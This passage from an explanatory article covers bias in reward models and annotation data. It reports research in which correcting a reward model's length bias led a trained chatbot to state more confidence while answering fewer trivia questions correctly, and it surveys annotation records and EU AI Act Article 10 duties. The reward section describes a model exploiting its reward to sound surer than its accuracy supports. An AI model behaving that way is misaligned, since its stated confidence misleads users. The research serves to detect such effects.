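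### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing one bias from a reward model may also strengthen another, because the biases can offset each other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named after this effect.

Suppose a reward model gives one point to long answers and one point to confident ones. Before training, 40% of a chatbot's answers are long and hesitant, 40% are short and confident, 10% are long and confident, and 10% are short and hesitant. Under the formula for preference training, with an optimization strength of 1, training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 61%. If the developer first removes the point for length, the share rises to 73%. The reward for confidence is the same in both cases, but the share rises more in the second because long, hesitant answers no longer earn a point for length.

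Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They trained a small version of Llama 3.2 with a leading open reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token in an answer. They used three penalty levels, including zero, and trained four times at each. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
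|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's stated confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

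How it did so is less certain. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models already tend to score it lower, so a length penalty further rewards a chatbot for sounding sure. But the penalty may also have removed useful reasoning or information, which could lower accuracy without changing which kinds of answer the reward model scored highly. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model.

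Standard tests of reward models can miss such side effects because they use a fixed set of answers, while the outcome of a correction also depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In the example above, such a test would show that the preference for length had gone and the preference for confidence was unchanged.

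They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all the answers to a set of prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them did so more strongly than they had originally favoured longer ones. A chatbot developer chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the second result matters more.

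Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select its answers, doing this with at least two different starting models, and measuring the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their accuracy. The rewritten pairs and the agreement penalty described earlier would both need this kind of test, which can only detect changes in the features that developers choose to measure.

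### Records that make a skew traceable

Several of these corrections are possible only if the dataset's makers kept the right records. A team that stored only majority labels can't reweight its annotators or combine their answers another way. If a team stores every label with an anonymous annotator ID, later researchers can do both, and they can check whether a few people caused a skew. Population weights also require the annotators' traits, and Eckman and colleagues note that publishing either the weights or the traits can threaten privacy.

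Other information belongs in a data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018. It describes a dataset's texts and the people who wrote and labelled them. Users of the Davidson tweets could have learned from such a statement that a keyword search had brought in many AAE tweets and few harmless ones. To trace a skew to the labelling process, researchers also need the exact guidelines, the screen layout, the screening rules and the method of combining labels. If a language model supplied the labels, they need its version and the prompt.

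### Annotation duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk AI systems must properly manage their training, validation and testing data, including its "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". They must also state their assumptions about what the data should measure, which in practice means deciding whether a label records a fact, a rule or an opinion. They must look for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and as free of errors as possible.

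The duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which may exclude many chatbots and text classifiers. Article 10 also doesn't require developers to keep a record of each annotator's labels or to publish their annotation guidelines, so outsiders may still be unable to trace a skew.

None of these duties applies yet. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless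 their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation allows more developers to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help teams that want to weight annotators by ethnicity or political opinion, although the regulation's explanation of the change doesn't mention annotators.
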